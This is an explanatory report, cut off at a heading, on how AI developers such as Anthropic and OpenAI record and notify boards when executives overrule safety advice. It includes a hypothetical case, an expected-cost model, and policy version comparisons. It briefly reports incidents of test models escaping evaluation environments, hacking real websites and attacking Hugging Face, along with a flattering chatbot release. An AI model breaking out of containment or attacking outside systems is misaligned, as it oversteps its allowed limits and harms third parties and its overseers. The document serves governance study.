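# Recording and disclosing leadership overrides of AI safety recommendations

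## What an override is, and how a record of it could change the decision

Companies that build the most capable AI models employ people to judge how dangerous a new model is and recommend what to do about it, such as delaying the release or adding a safeguard first. These people seldom make the final decision. An override is a decision by someone with authority, usually a chief executive, to proceed against a safety recommendation they have received. An override record is a written statement of the advice, the decision, the reasons and the person who decided. The British government, the US drug regulator and NASA have recorded their own overrides for years, and AI developers and lawmakers have begun to adopt parts of the practice. People still disagree about whether a written record prevents unsafe decisions or only shows later who made them.

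### An invented case

A developer plans to release a model on June 1. On May 18 its safety team finds that the filters meant to block help with cyberattacks fail too often. The team advises the chief executive in writing to wait six weeks while engineers rebuild them. She reads the memo and decides on May 28 to release on time. She writes a page of reasons: a competitor will launch the same week, few users have the skill to exploit the worst failures, and the engineers can improve the filters after release. The developer releases the model on June 1.

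What happens next depends on who receives that page, and when. If it stays in the chief executive's files, no one will read it unless they go looking for it. If she sends it to the directors on May 28, they have four days to call a meeting and, if the company's rules allow, order her to wait. If the directors first see it at a quarterly meeting in late July, the six weeks the safety team asked for have already passed, and the directors can only order changes to a model the public has used since June. A regulator who receives the page can ask questions and, depending on the law, investigate. Customers who read it can switch to another company.

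This case separates five things that people often confuse: a record, notification, approval, a veto and public disclosure. A record exists as soon as the chief executive has written the page, even if nobody else reads it. Notification means telling a board, a trust or a regulator about a decision without needing its consent. The directors in July have received a notification, and so have directors in May who lack the power to stop her. Approval is consent that must come before a decision takes effect, so the model is not released if the directors say nothing. Under a veto, the release goes ahead unless the directors refuse in time, so a veto is of little use to a board that hears late. Public disclosure lets anyone see the decision, or some of the reasons for it, but gives nobody formal power over it.

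Any of these can exist without the others. A board can approve a release without learning that the safety team opposed it, and a company can publish its reasons for a release but leave out the advice against it. In practice, companies combine them. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notifies its board and an outside trust of most decisions about its models' risks and needs their approval in one defined situation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to reverse an executive decision. This power resembles a veto, but the directors can also use it after the fact.

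Some outside groups want to go further and take away leadership's power to override. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, proposed in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that an internal team should report on each plan to use a new model inside the company, and that a separate, independent board, rather than the chief executive, should make the final decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override its internal advisory group, which would give the group a veto.

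### Who advises, decides and oversees

Developers usually set out who decides in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a fairly typical example, Google defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards, tests its models to find out when they reach those levels, and prepares safeguards for that point. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies included conditions for halting a deployment, and all twelve included some provision for accountability, though what the companies meant by it varied a good deal.

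Specialists normally test the model and advise, executives decide, and a board oversees. According to METR's comparison, Microsoft staff send a recommendation and the test results to the executives in charge of AI governance, who make the final decision. Amazon's senior leaders review the evaluation of a model's safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision". Cohere's chief executive has delegated the final authority to the chief scientist. At Meta, a leadership team approves the release or asks for more tests or safeguards. At the South Korean company Naver, however, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. An override at Naver would therefore come from the body that receives the notification at other companies.

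Other companies' published policies make it hard to tell who decides. Google describes legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures" but does not name the person or committee at the top. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades frameworks on points like these, including whether a company names an owner for every key risk, has a management risk committee that meets regularly, and has a protocol for deciding whether to proceed. The framework of G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, earned 90 percent for its committee and zero for risk owners. An override record that attributes a decision to "leadership" omits the name of whoever made it, which is the entry most likely to make anyone careful.

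Overrides are also harder for outsiders to scrutinize when they concern internal use rather than public release. Developers use new models internally, often for their own research, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that outsiders know far less about how companies make decisions about this use. If the chief executive in the hypothetical example had overruled advice against giving the model to her own engineers, there would have been no public launch to prompt questions from outside the company.

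### Overrides, noncompliance and disagreement

Noncompliance is a breach of a company's own safety policy, and it can happen without an override. Anthropic (2026) admitted in an October 2024 entry on its policy page that it had completed a round of evaluations three days later than its policy's three-month interval allowed, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The entry does not describe any executive rejecting advice. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months.

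An override does not necessarily break company policy. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, leadership "can approve or reject" the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so a rejection is within the rules. The hypothetical chief executive's override is also noncompliance if her company's framework forbids releasing such a model until the filters work, but not if the framework leaves that judgment to her.

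Both companies let staff report suspected breaches, and Anthropic commits to promptly notifying its board of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. But a permitted override is not a breach, so if an employee reports one through a channel for breaches, an investigator could correctly close the case. A company that wants its directors to hear about overrides needs a rule that explicitly covers them.

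An override occurs only when someone with authority receives advice from the people whose job is to judge risk and then decides against it. Most disagreement among staff is neither an override nor noncompliance. For example, two engineers on the safety team may read the filter tests differently, and one of them may think six weeks is far too long. If a log included such differences of opinion, they would bury the few entries that a director needs to see. However, this definition doesn't cover decisions that an executive makes before the advice arrives, and OpenAI's leadership may make decisions without the advisory group's participation.

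### How a record could work

If the chief executive knows before she decides that she will have to write a record of any override, she may imagine a court, a board or a newspaper finding her name under a warning that turned out to be right. The record then deters her by making a bad decision a greater risk to her personally. This works only if she believes that harm is reasonably likely and that somebody will eventually read what she wrote. Experiments can test whether people decide differently when they must justify themselves.

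A record can also alert someone who has the power to stop the decision, and this depends little on how much the chief executive fears blame. The record must reach that person before the release and present the safety team's advice fairly. The person must also be confident enough to disagree with the chief executive, which is a lot to ask of directors who learn most of what they know about the company from its executives.

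Finally, the record might help people learn from the decision afterwards and assign blame for it. If a serious attack follows the release, investigators can see whether the safety team foresaw it and what the chief executive knew. This comes too late to affect that release, but it may improve later ones. Overrides that turn out well are hard to learn from. If each of twenty overrides carried a 2 percent chance of serious harm, all twenty would pass without serious harm about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). An executive looking back might then conclude that the safety team worries too much, even though the team had been right about the risk every time.

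The opposite risk is that a record protects the person who made the decision. It shows that the chief executive asked for advice, read it, weighed it and gave reasons. If harm follows, she can answer that she followed the process, and a board or a court may accept that as evidence of care. The danger is greater when the document contains only the case for going ahead. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements. Under it, the company documents a justification for why a model's risks are acceptable, informed by the advisory group's recommendations. This justification is an override record only if it also states that the advisers recommended something else. Written records might also affect the advice, because a safety team that expects its memo to surface in a lawsuit may write a milder one or make its strongest points aloud.

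### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, releasing on time is worth 10 to the chief executive, counting only her own interests. The chance of serious harm is 2 percent, and if harm follows, she loses 100. Her expected loss is 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is well below 10, so she releases on time.

Now the company requires a private record. She can no longer plead ignorance because she has signed it, so her personal loss if harm follows rises to 300. Her expected loss is 0.02 × 300 = 6, and she still releases. Next the company also sends the record to the board before the release. The board objects half the time, and an objection makes her lose 10 in standing with the directors, whether or not she then goes ahead. That adds 0.5 × 10 = 5, which brings her expected loss to 11, so she waits.

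If the record instead halves the blame she would face later, her loss if harm occurs falls from 100 to 50, and her expected loss falls to 1. Releasing is then more attractive to her than it was without a record.

| Arrangement | Expected cost to her | Value of releasing, less cost | Chance of harm above which she waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 2 | 8 | 10% |
| Private record | 6 | 4 | 3.3% |
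| Board that objects half the time, no added blame | 7 | 3 | 5% |
| Private record and the same board | 11 | −1 | 1.7% |
| Record that halves later blame | 1 | 9 | 20% |

The last column gives the chance of harm at which her expected cost equals 10. The private record would stop releases that carry a risk of between 3.3 and 10 percent. It fails here because the risk is only 2 percent, and the personal cost of harm would have to exceed 500 before the record alone changed her mind. Deterrence through later blame is thus weakest against severe, improbable harms, and frontier safety frameworks deal largely with such harms. The board alone also fails to change her decision, but the board and the record together raise her expected cost above 10.

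The 100 and the 300 also include only the chief executive's own losses. The public could lose far more in a serious cyberattack, but she weighs that loss only to the extent that the law, the board or her conscience makes her.

Requiring her to get a board's approval would change the result in another way. Suppose the private record is in place, the board refuses half the time, and she loses only the release when it refuses. Asking for approval is then worth half of 10 − 6, or 2, so she asks every time. The board stops half of the releases even though it doesn't deter her from seeking any of them.

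## Anthropic's rules for notifying its board and trust

Anthropic notifies its board and an outside trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the directors and whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The current rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and was still listed by Anthropic as the latest version on December 2. The policy is voluntary, and the company covers its legal reporting duties in separate documents.

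### From a draft to a decision

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are, what it has done about the dangers, and why it is continuing. Each report covers every model the public can use, as well as internal models that could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

Company specialists assess the risks and draft a report. Other employees comment on the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or deploy. After approving the report, they "promptly" send their decision,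 the report and the internal comments to the board and the trust.

Suppose a researcher writes in the comments that the company should withdraw a model until engineers fix its safeguards, and the chief executive and the RSO approve the report anyway. The directors and trustees would have the advice, the decision and the names of the people who made it, but perhaps not their reasons for rejecting the advice. Anthropic must explain in the report why it believes the benefits justify the risks, but it does not require anyone to answer a particular objection.

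The directors would also see only written comments, so they would miss an objection that a researcher raised in a meeting or a warning that the drafters cut before they circulated the text. The RSO's duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions, so the chief executive apparently needs the RSO's agreement, but the policy does not say what happens if the two disagree.

Some warnings may never appear in a Risk Report, such as the hypothetical safety team's concern about cyberattacks. Version 3.4 sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic can add other threats to a report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz (2026) called it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threats, though he understood the argument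 that they are not catastrophic enough on their own.

### Before or after the company moves ahead

An older version of the rules, version 2.2, which Anthropic adopted in May 2025, required earlier notice. Specialists wrote a Capability Report on each model that needed full testing, arguing that the model was still well short of the dangerous thresholds. If they could not show this, they had to write a Safeguards Report arguing that the protections were strong enough. Both reports included recommendations on deployment. If the chief executive and the RSO decided to proceed, they had to share the decision with the board and the trust "before moving forward".

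Version 2.2 therefore came closer to producing an override record. Before a model's release, a director could compare a written recommendation about that model with the decision on it. Under version 3.4, directors receive one report covering many models, most of them already in use, and the report does not have to include a recommendation from staff. The notice comes after executives approve the report, and no rule requires it to come before a release.

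Even the old notice requirement was a weak check. It set no minimum period, so an email sent an hour before the release would have been enough, and neither the board nor the trust had the power to refuse. Version 3.4 is better in one respect, because staff now comment before the decision. Under version 2.2, their comments were generally used to improve later reports, and the executives would "likely" ask for them before deciding only on high-stakes issues.

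| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Report on a model's capabilities or safeguards | Risk Report on all covered models |
| Staff comments | Before the decision only for high-stakes issues | Before the decision |
| Notice to board and trust | Before the company moves forward | Promptly after executives approve the report |
| What they receive | Decision, report, internal and external comments | Decision, report, internal comments |
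| Consent of board and trust | Not needed | Needed if the case rests heavily on risks from other developers |
| Public information on possible breaches | Company will release it periodically | Company may give notice of serious, substantiated cases |

Between Risk Reports, version 3.4 requires Anthropic to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed in public. However, the process for sending staff comments to the board applies only to Risk Reports. The company regularly briefs the trust on training, test results and safeguards, so the trustees might hear of a dispute that way. If Anthropic starts using a high-risk model internally between reports, the next report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This helps the company learn from the decision, but the model has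 been in use for months by then.

Suppose the hypothetical chief executive worked under these rules, and that she decided on May 28 to release on June 1 after her safety team had warned her about filters against biological weapons. Version 2.2 would have given the directors up to four days' notice. Under version 3.4, if the last Risk Report came out in April, the next could come as late as October. The directors might learn of the warning only then, and only if someone repeated it in comments on the new draft.

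### When the board and trust must agree

The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a company's models add little danger because other developers' models already pose the same danger. For example, Anthropic might conclude that models like its own carry a high risk of helping someone build a biological weapon, but release a new one because a terrorist could get the same help from a competitor's model. In such cases, the Risk Report must also compare the company with its competitors and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

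The strongest check makes sense here because every developer in a race can make this argument, and each can be right about its own small contribution while the total danger grows. But the executives who would face the vote largely control whether it happens. They do not need the comparison if they conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* rated the risk as low or very low in all four of its categories, and concluded on that basis that the company's work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The RSO, who helps make the decision, also makes the judgment calls on how to interpret the policy. An executive who wanted to avoid a vote would have a reason to prefer the lower of two defensible ratings.

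Other employees can act as a partial check on this. Anthropic must show the complete report to at least 200 of them and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the complete report. Anthropic said it narrowed the group because the company was growing and some of the information had become too sensitive.

The board must approve every change to the policy itself, after consulting the trust. The chief executive and the RSO therefore need the directors' consent to change a threshold, but not to overrule their staff on a deployment. Anthropic must also publish each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect, with a record of the differences, so policy changes are better documented in public than decisions to reject staff warnings.

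Changing a rule can also make an override unnecessary. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" certain attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company acknowledged in August that its models might significantly help such attackers but said they did not meet the new threshold. It said the new threshold more closely fit the threat it was worried about. Mowshowitz expects developers to alter or sidestep a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He argues that they should honor it even then, because they made the commitment to guard against rationalizing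 under pressure.

### How staff report a breach

Anthropic has a separate procedure for noncompliance. Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and the options must include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the report is about the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive.

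The company must then investigate promptly, document what it finds, correct any breach in proportion to its seriousness and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. Every quarter it updates the board on reports of possible noncompliance, including those it could not substantiate. It must tell the board promptly about a substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk, and it "may" also tell the public.

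This is an improvement on version 2.2, under which anonymous reports went to the RSO and reached directors separately only when they concerned the RSO. Anthropic announced in March 2026 that it had added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. The duty to investigate applies to reports, so an informal conversation does not start an investigation. That may encourage employees to ask questions they would hesitate to put in a formal complaint, but it also means that a concern raised only informally may never appear in the quarterly update.

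AIWI, a whistleblower group, pointed out that the first published version of the procedure covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handled other misconduct and violations of law under policies it had not published at the time. Reports went through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. AIWI read the text as letting research partners and evaluation organizations file reports too.

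An override that breaks no rule falls outside this procedure. However, the chief executive and the RSO must pass their specialists' written comments on to the board, so they would breach the policy if they rejected the specialists' advice and then withheld those comments. An employee who wanted to challenge an override would therefore do better to ask whether the directors received the objection than to report the decision. In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised staff a way to raise broader concerns, including about the models' overall risk, but it does not repeat this promise among the governance commitments in version 3.4.

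The company must also hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that staff comments had reached the board, but would not judge whether the decision was wise.

### Lapses that Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic has disclosed lapses, but nothing it has published so far shows that an executive knowingly overruled a safety recommendation. In October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy, it described four shortfalls. Two were the late evaluations and the weak techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic had also replaced its placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous rule could be read as requiring an update. Finally, it had not designed its tests in one domain to show the safety margin the policy called for, which was meant to leave room for a sixfold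 increase in scale before a model became dangerous. The company said its methods could not predict this margin with confidence.

In three of the four cases, Anthropic's remedy included changing or clarifying the rule. The company concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. The same people broke the rules, judged that the breaches posed minimal risk and proposed the changes, although the changes may have been sensible corrections to a first attempt and the company volunteered them.

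Anthropic disclosed a much larger failure in its second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026. The company uses filters (classifiers) to block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web, Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find suspicious exchanges without searching the raw transcripts.

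Anthropic then had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but said that finding it was a reason to think other undiscovered gaps were more likely.

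The directors and trustees received the February report while this gap was still open. In it, Anthropic called the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February to low, because its earlier analysis left out the contractor platforms. Notification did not help, since the drafters could not tell the board about a danger they had overlooked. An employee who knew about the setting could have prevented the omission by commenting on the draft, which is a good reason to show drafts to many people.

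The August report also covered a second incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Mythos Preview was exposed without its biological filters for about two weeks. An outsider alerted the company in April, and it cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. The Next Web reported that no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Mowshowitz, who had doubted that Risk Reports would be useful, said he had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. Both judgments support Anthropic's self-reporting, though outsiders cannot tell what it has left out.

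A lapse is also an override if someone warned a decision-maker beforehand and the decision-maker chose to continue, but companies seldom volunteer that information. In three incidents, Anthropic's models accidentally got onto the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations and hacked real websites. The company discovered this only when it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after similar failures at OpenAI. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident. Without an answer, these incidents count only as lapses.

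Anthropic promised in version 2.2 to provide periodic information on reports of possible breaches, but the entries on its policy page through May 2026 mention no staff report that it investigated and substantiated. The entries also do not give the number of reports, so readers cannot tell whether employees filed none or the board heard about several every quarter.

### Disagreement inside the Risk Reports

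Anthropic has sometimes published its own staff's criticism. In October 2025, before Risk Reports became a requirement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the company's models to be very low but not negligible. The company released it with a separate internal review, signed by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and an independent review by METR. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to send staff comments to the board and the trust but does not require it to publish them.

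The evidence of disagreement in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes from a review of the report's misalignment assessment by Claude, the company's own model. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave Claude access to internal messages, documents and code and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. In a review that took 24 minutes, Claude noted its own conflict of interest, called the section largely faithful and made three criticisms. The most relevant criticism concerned an incident that Anthropic had redacted in full. Claude considered the incident among the most informative about whether the models were aligned, and argued that the company could have published an abstract version.

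Claude also wrote that the decision to raise the rating for misalignment "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anthropic had raised the rating from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents and did not plan to slow development broadly. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low" but that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. The people who wanted more caution seem to have won, so the episode doesn't look like an override.

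The published account is still a poor record of a disagreement, because it leaves out who took which side and what they recommended. The directors may know more, since they receive the internal comments. The public learned of the dispute because a model with access to the company's messages mentioned it and Anthropic chose to leave the sentence in. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail.

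### What METR found in the February report

An outside reviewer can compare a company's summary of its evidence with the evidence itself. METR did this for one section of the February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this.

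The models had become too good for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five of the 16 gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with those five by direct message, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

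METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it had read only summaries of the conversations. It noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic had not asked employees who gave reassuring answers to reconsider, so any corrections were likely to make the results more reassuring. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that the company would use it to rule a dangerous capability in or out.

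The answer choices were a bigger problem. The most reassuring one was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have picked the same answer as one who put it at 40 percent. Anthropic could have published the same sentence about its staff even if all 16 had put the chance at 40 percent, which hardly anyone would call very low.

METR also objected that AI could speed up research to a dangerous pace without automating all of it. For example, models might run every experiment while people still chose the direction. The report had addressed only full automation.

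METR nonetheless agreed with the conclusion, relying on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the model's months of public use, during which no one had credibly reported it automating a risky field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. The evidence from public use came after the release, so nobody could have used it to decide whether to release the model.

Anthropic received METR's list of disagreements on March 25, a draft review on April 14 and the finished text on April 27. METR wrote a second version to reflect corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and published both versions on May 8 (METR, 2026). It expected Anthropic to state that one participant had never directly answered, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. These corrections would make the summary accurate but would not strengthen the survey, and METR kept in the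 second version its main objections to the reasoning.

METR's review also did not cover the sections on chemical and biological weapons, which contained the more serious error about the contractor platforms. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, because both sides were still testing the process, but it did not do so and removed nothing. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Under version 3.4, a formal external reviewer must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish criticism of the report and of Anthropic's conduct.

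### The trust's power to call in a reviewer

Version 3.2 took effect on April 29, two days after METR delivered its finished review, and gave the trust a larger role. The trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. The new version also formally requires regular briefings for the trust.

Without such a request, Anthropic must commission a review only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The trust can require a review even when neither condition holds, and it can ask for the review to stay private.

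If the internal comments showed that specialists had objected to a release, the trustees could have independent experts examine the evidence. The experts would probably report too late to affect the release. Anthropic has a week after sending a report to the board and the trust to share it with reviewers, and it asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving it. The policy does not suspend the executives' decision in the meantime. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may later make this a requirement.

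Both The Next Web and Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not requested a review by the time Anthropic published the August report. Mowshowitz thought it should request one for the next report at the latest, which is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027 under the policy's timetable. The trustees can also comment publicly in Anthropic's annual Public Benefit Report, which ends with a commentary from the trust (Anthropic, 2026).

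Anthropic has meanwhile arranged more outside scrutiny without being asked by the trust. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Evaluators with this access have a better chance of noticing that a safety team recommended something other than what the company did. A reviewer who gets only a finished report and selected supporting documents depends on the company to include any objections.

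## OpenAI's advisory group and the warnings before its models attacked Hugging Face

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a new model needs. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the decision. In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Months earlier, two employees had emailed executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. Press accounts of the emails do not mention the SAG or the SSC.

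### How advice becomes a decision

The rules are in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of version 2 for details on how the company governs deployments.

Before a deployment, staff test the model for dangerous abilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. They send the results to the SAG, which judges whether the model has reached the "High" threshold, by significantly increasing an existing danger, or the "Critical" threshold, by creating a new kind of danger. If it has reached either, staff write a second report on how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend deployment, more tests, stronger safeguards, or a more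 limited release. This process would cover the hypothetical safety team's warning about cyberattack filters, which at Anthropic might never appear in a Risk Report.

The SAG is not very independent of the people it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. A member who often objects may not be reappointed. The group also has to "strive" for recommendations that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. OpenAI does not name the members in the framework. According to Obsolete's April 2025 article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the chair at the time was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years.

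The SAG has the final say on whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. A decision that a model falls outside the framework can matter more than any recommendation, because leadership then receives no advice to accept or reject. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report the day before it published version 2 of the framework. According to Obsolete, OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, but the company had earlier released a research tool weeks before publishing a safety report that called the tool a frontier model.

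The framework also covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It therefore did not clearly apply to the flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in 2025 despite some testers' doubts. The attack on Hugging Face also did far less harm than this definition requires, although the SAG does assess the abilities that made it possible.

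### What a rejection leaves in writing

OpenAI promises to document the reports the SAG receives and the group's decision and reasoning, but not leadership's response. The Frontier Governance Framework partly fills this gap by requiring a justification. The SAG's records and that justification could together serve as an override record, but OpenAI does not require anyone to combine them, name the person who decided or answer the SAG's objections.

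Leadership also does not have to tell the SSC about a rejection before it takes effect. The committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision where necessary, but directors can only review or reverse a decision they know about. The Frontier Governance Framework requires OpenAI to present material changes in the framework to the SSC, but it does not guarantee that the committee will hear about rejected advice.

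Employees have a better chance of learning that leadership overruled the SAG, because they can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An employee who asked could see, for example, that the company had released a model without a safeguard the SAG recommended. Few companies offer their staff anything similar, but an employee has to suspect a problem before asking.

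The public is less likely to learn of a rejection. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning and any other context that was decisive in the decision. An objection that leadership rejected was presumably not decisive, so the company could leave it out without breaking this promise. It can also redact or summarize what it publishes.

The first version of the framework gave the directors much more information. Under the December 2023 rules, the SAG's chair sent each case to leadership and the board at the same time, along with proposed next steps and the reasons for them (OpenAI, 2023). The directors also received a monthly risk report and other appropriate documents "without needing to proactively ask".

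| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the SAG's advice | Leadership and the board | Leadership |
| Other information for directors | Monthly report and appropriate documents, without asking | Reports that the SSC requires |
| What OpenAI documents | Reports and decisions | Reports to the SAG, and the SAG's decision and reasoning |
| What staff can see | Reports and decisions, with redactions | Summary of results and advice, on request |
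| Who appoints the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Final decision | Leadership | Leadership |
| Board's power | Can reverse a decision | Can reverse a decision |

In the hypothetical case, the safety team gave its advice on May 18 for a release on June 1. Under the 2023 rules, the directors could have had the advice two weeks before the release, even before the chief executive decided, but under the 2025 rules they might never see it. The board can reverse her decision under both versions, but that power is far less useful if the directors don't know what the safety team advised.

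OpenAI listed twelve key changes when it published version 2. The entry on governance, headed "Clarify the governance process", does not mention that directors would no longer automatically receive the SAG's advice, so a director who relied on the list would not have known to ask for it. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the change, since it was releasing models more often and by 2025 had a specialized board committee that could decide what it needed to see. Executives may also brief the committee more fully than the rules require.

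### The committee's power to halt a release

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Its original members included chief executive Sam Altman and several managers whose work it would oversee. In September 2024, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and OpenAI director, became its chair, and Altman left the committee. OpenAI said then that the committee could, with the full board, delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

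Two state attorneys general secured this power when OpenAI wanted to reorganize its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Kathleen Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters, could have gone to court to stop the reorganization. In October 2025 they agreed not to, in return for commitments about safety and the nonprofit's control.

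The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit. It can require the business to add safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information given to the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Jennings also secured advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance.

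These terms give the committee a stronger formal power over an ordinary release than either Anthropic's board or its trust has, and make that power harder to remove quietly. However, they do not require executives to tell the committee when they reject the SAG's advice. The chair's right to information depends on what reaches the company's directors, so if executives do not tell the directors about an override, he could miss it even if he attends every meeting.

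Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee stops releases, persuades executives to delay them before it has to order a stop, or approves everything.

### What the directors were told about earlier reviews

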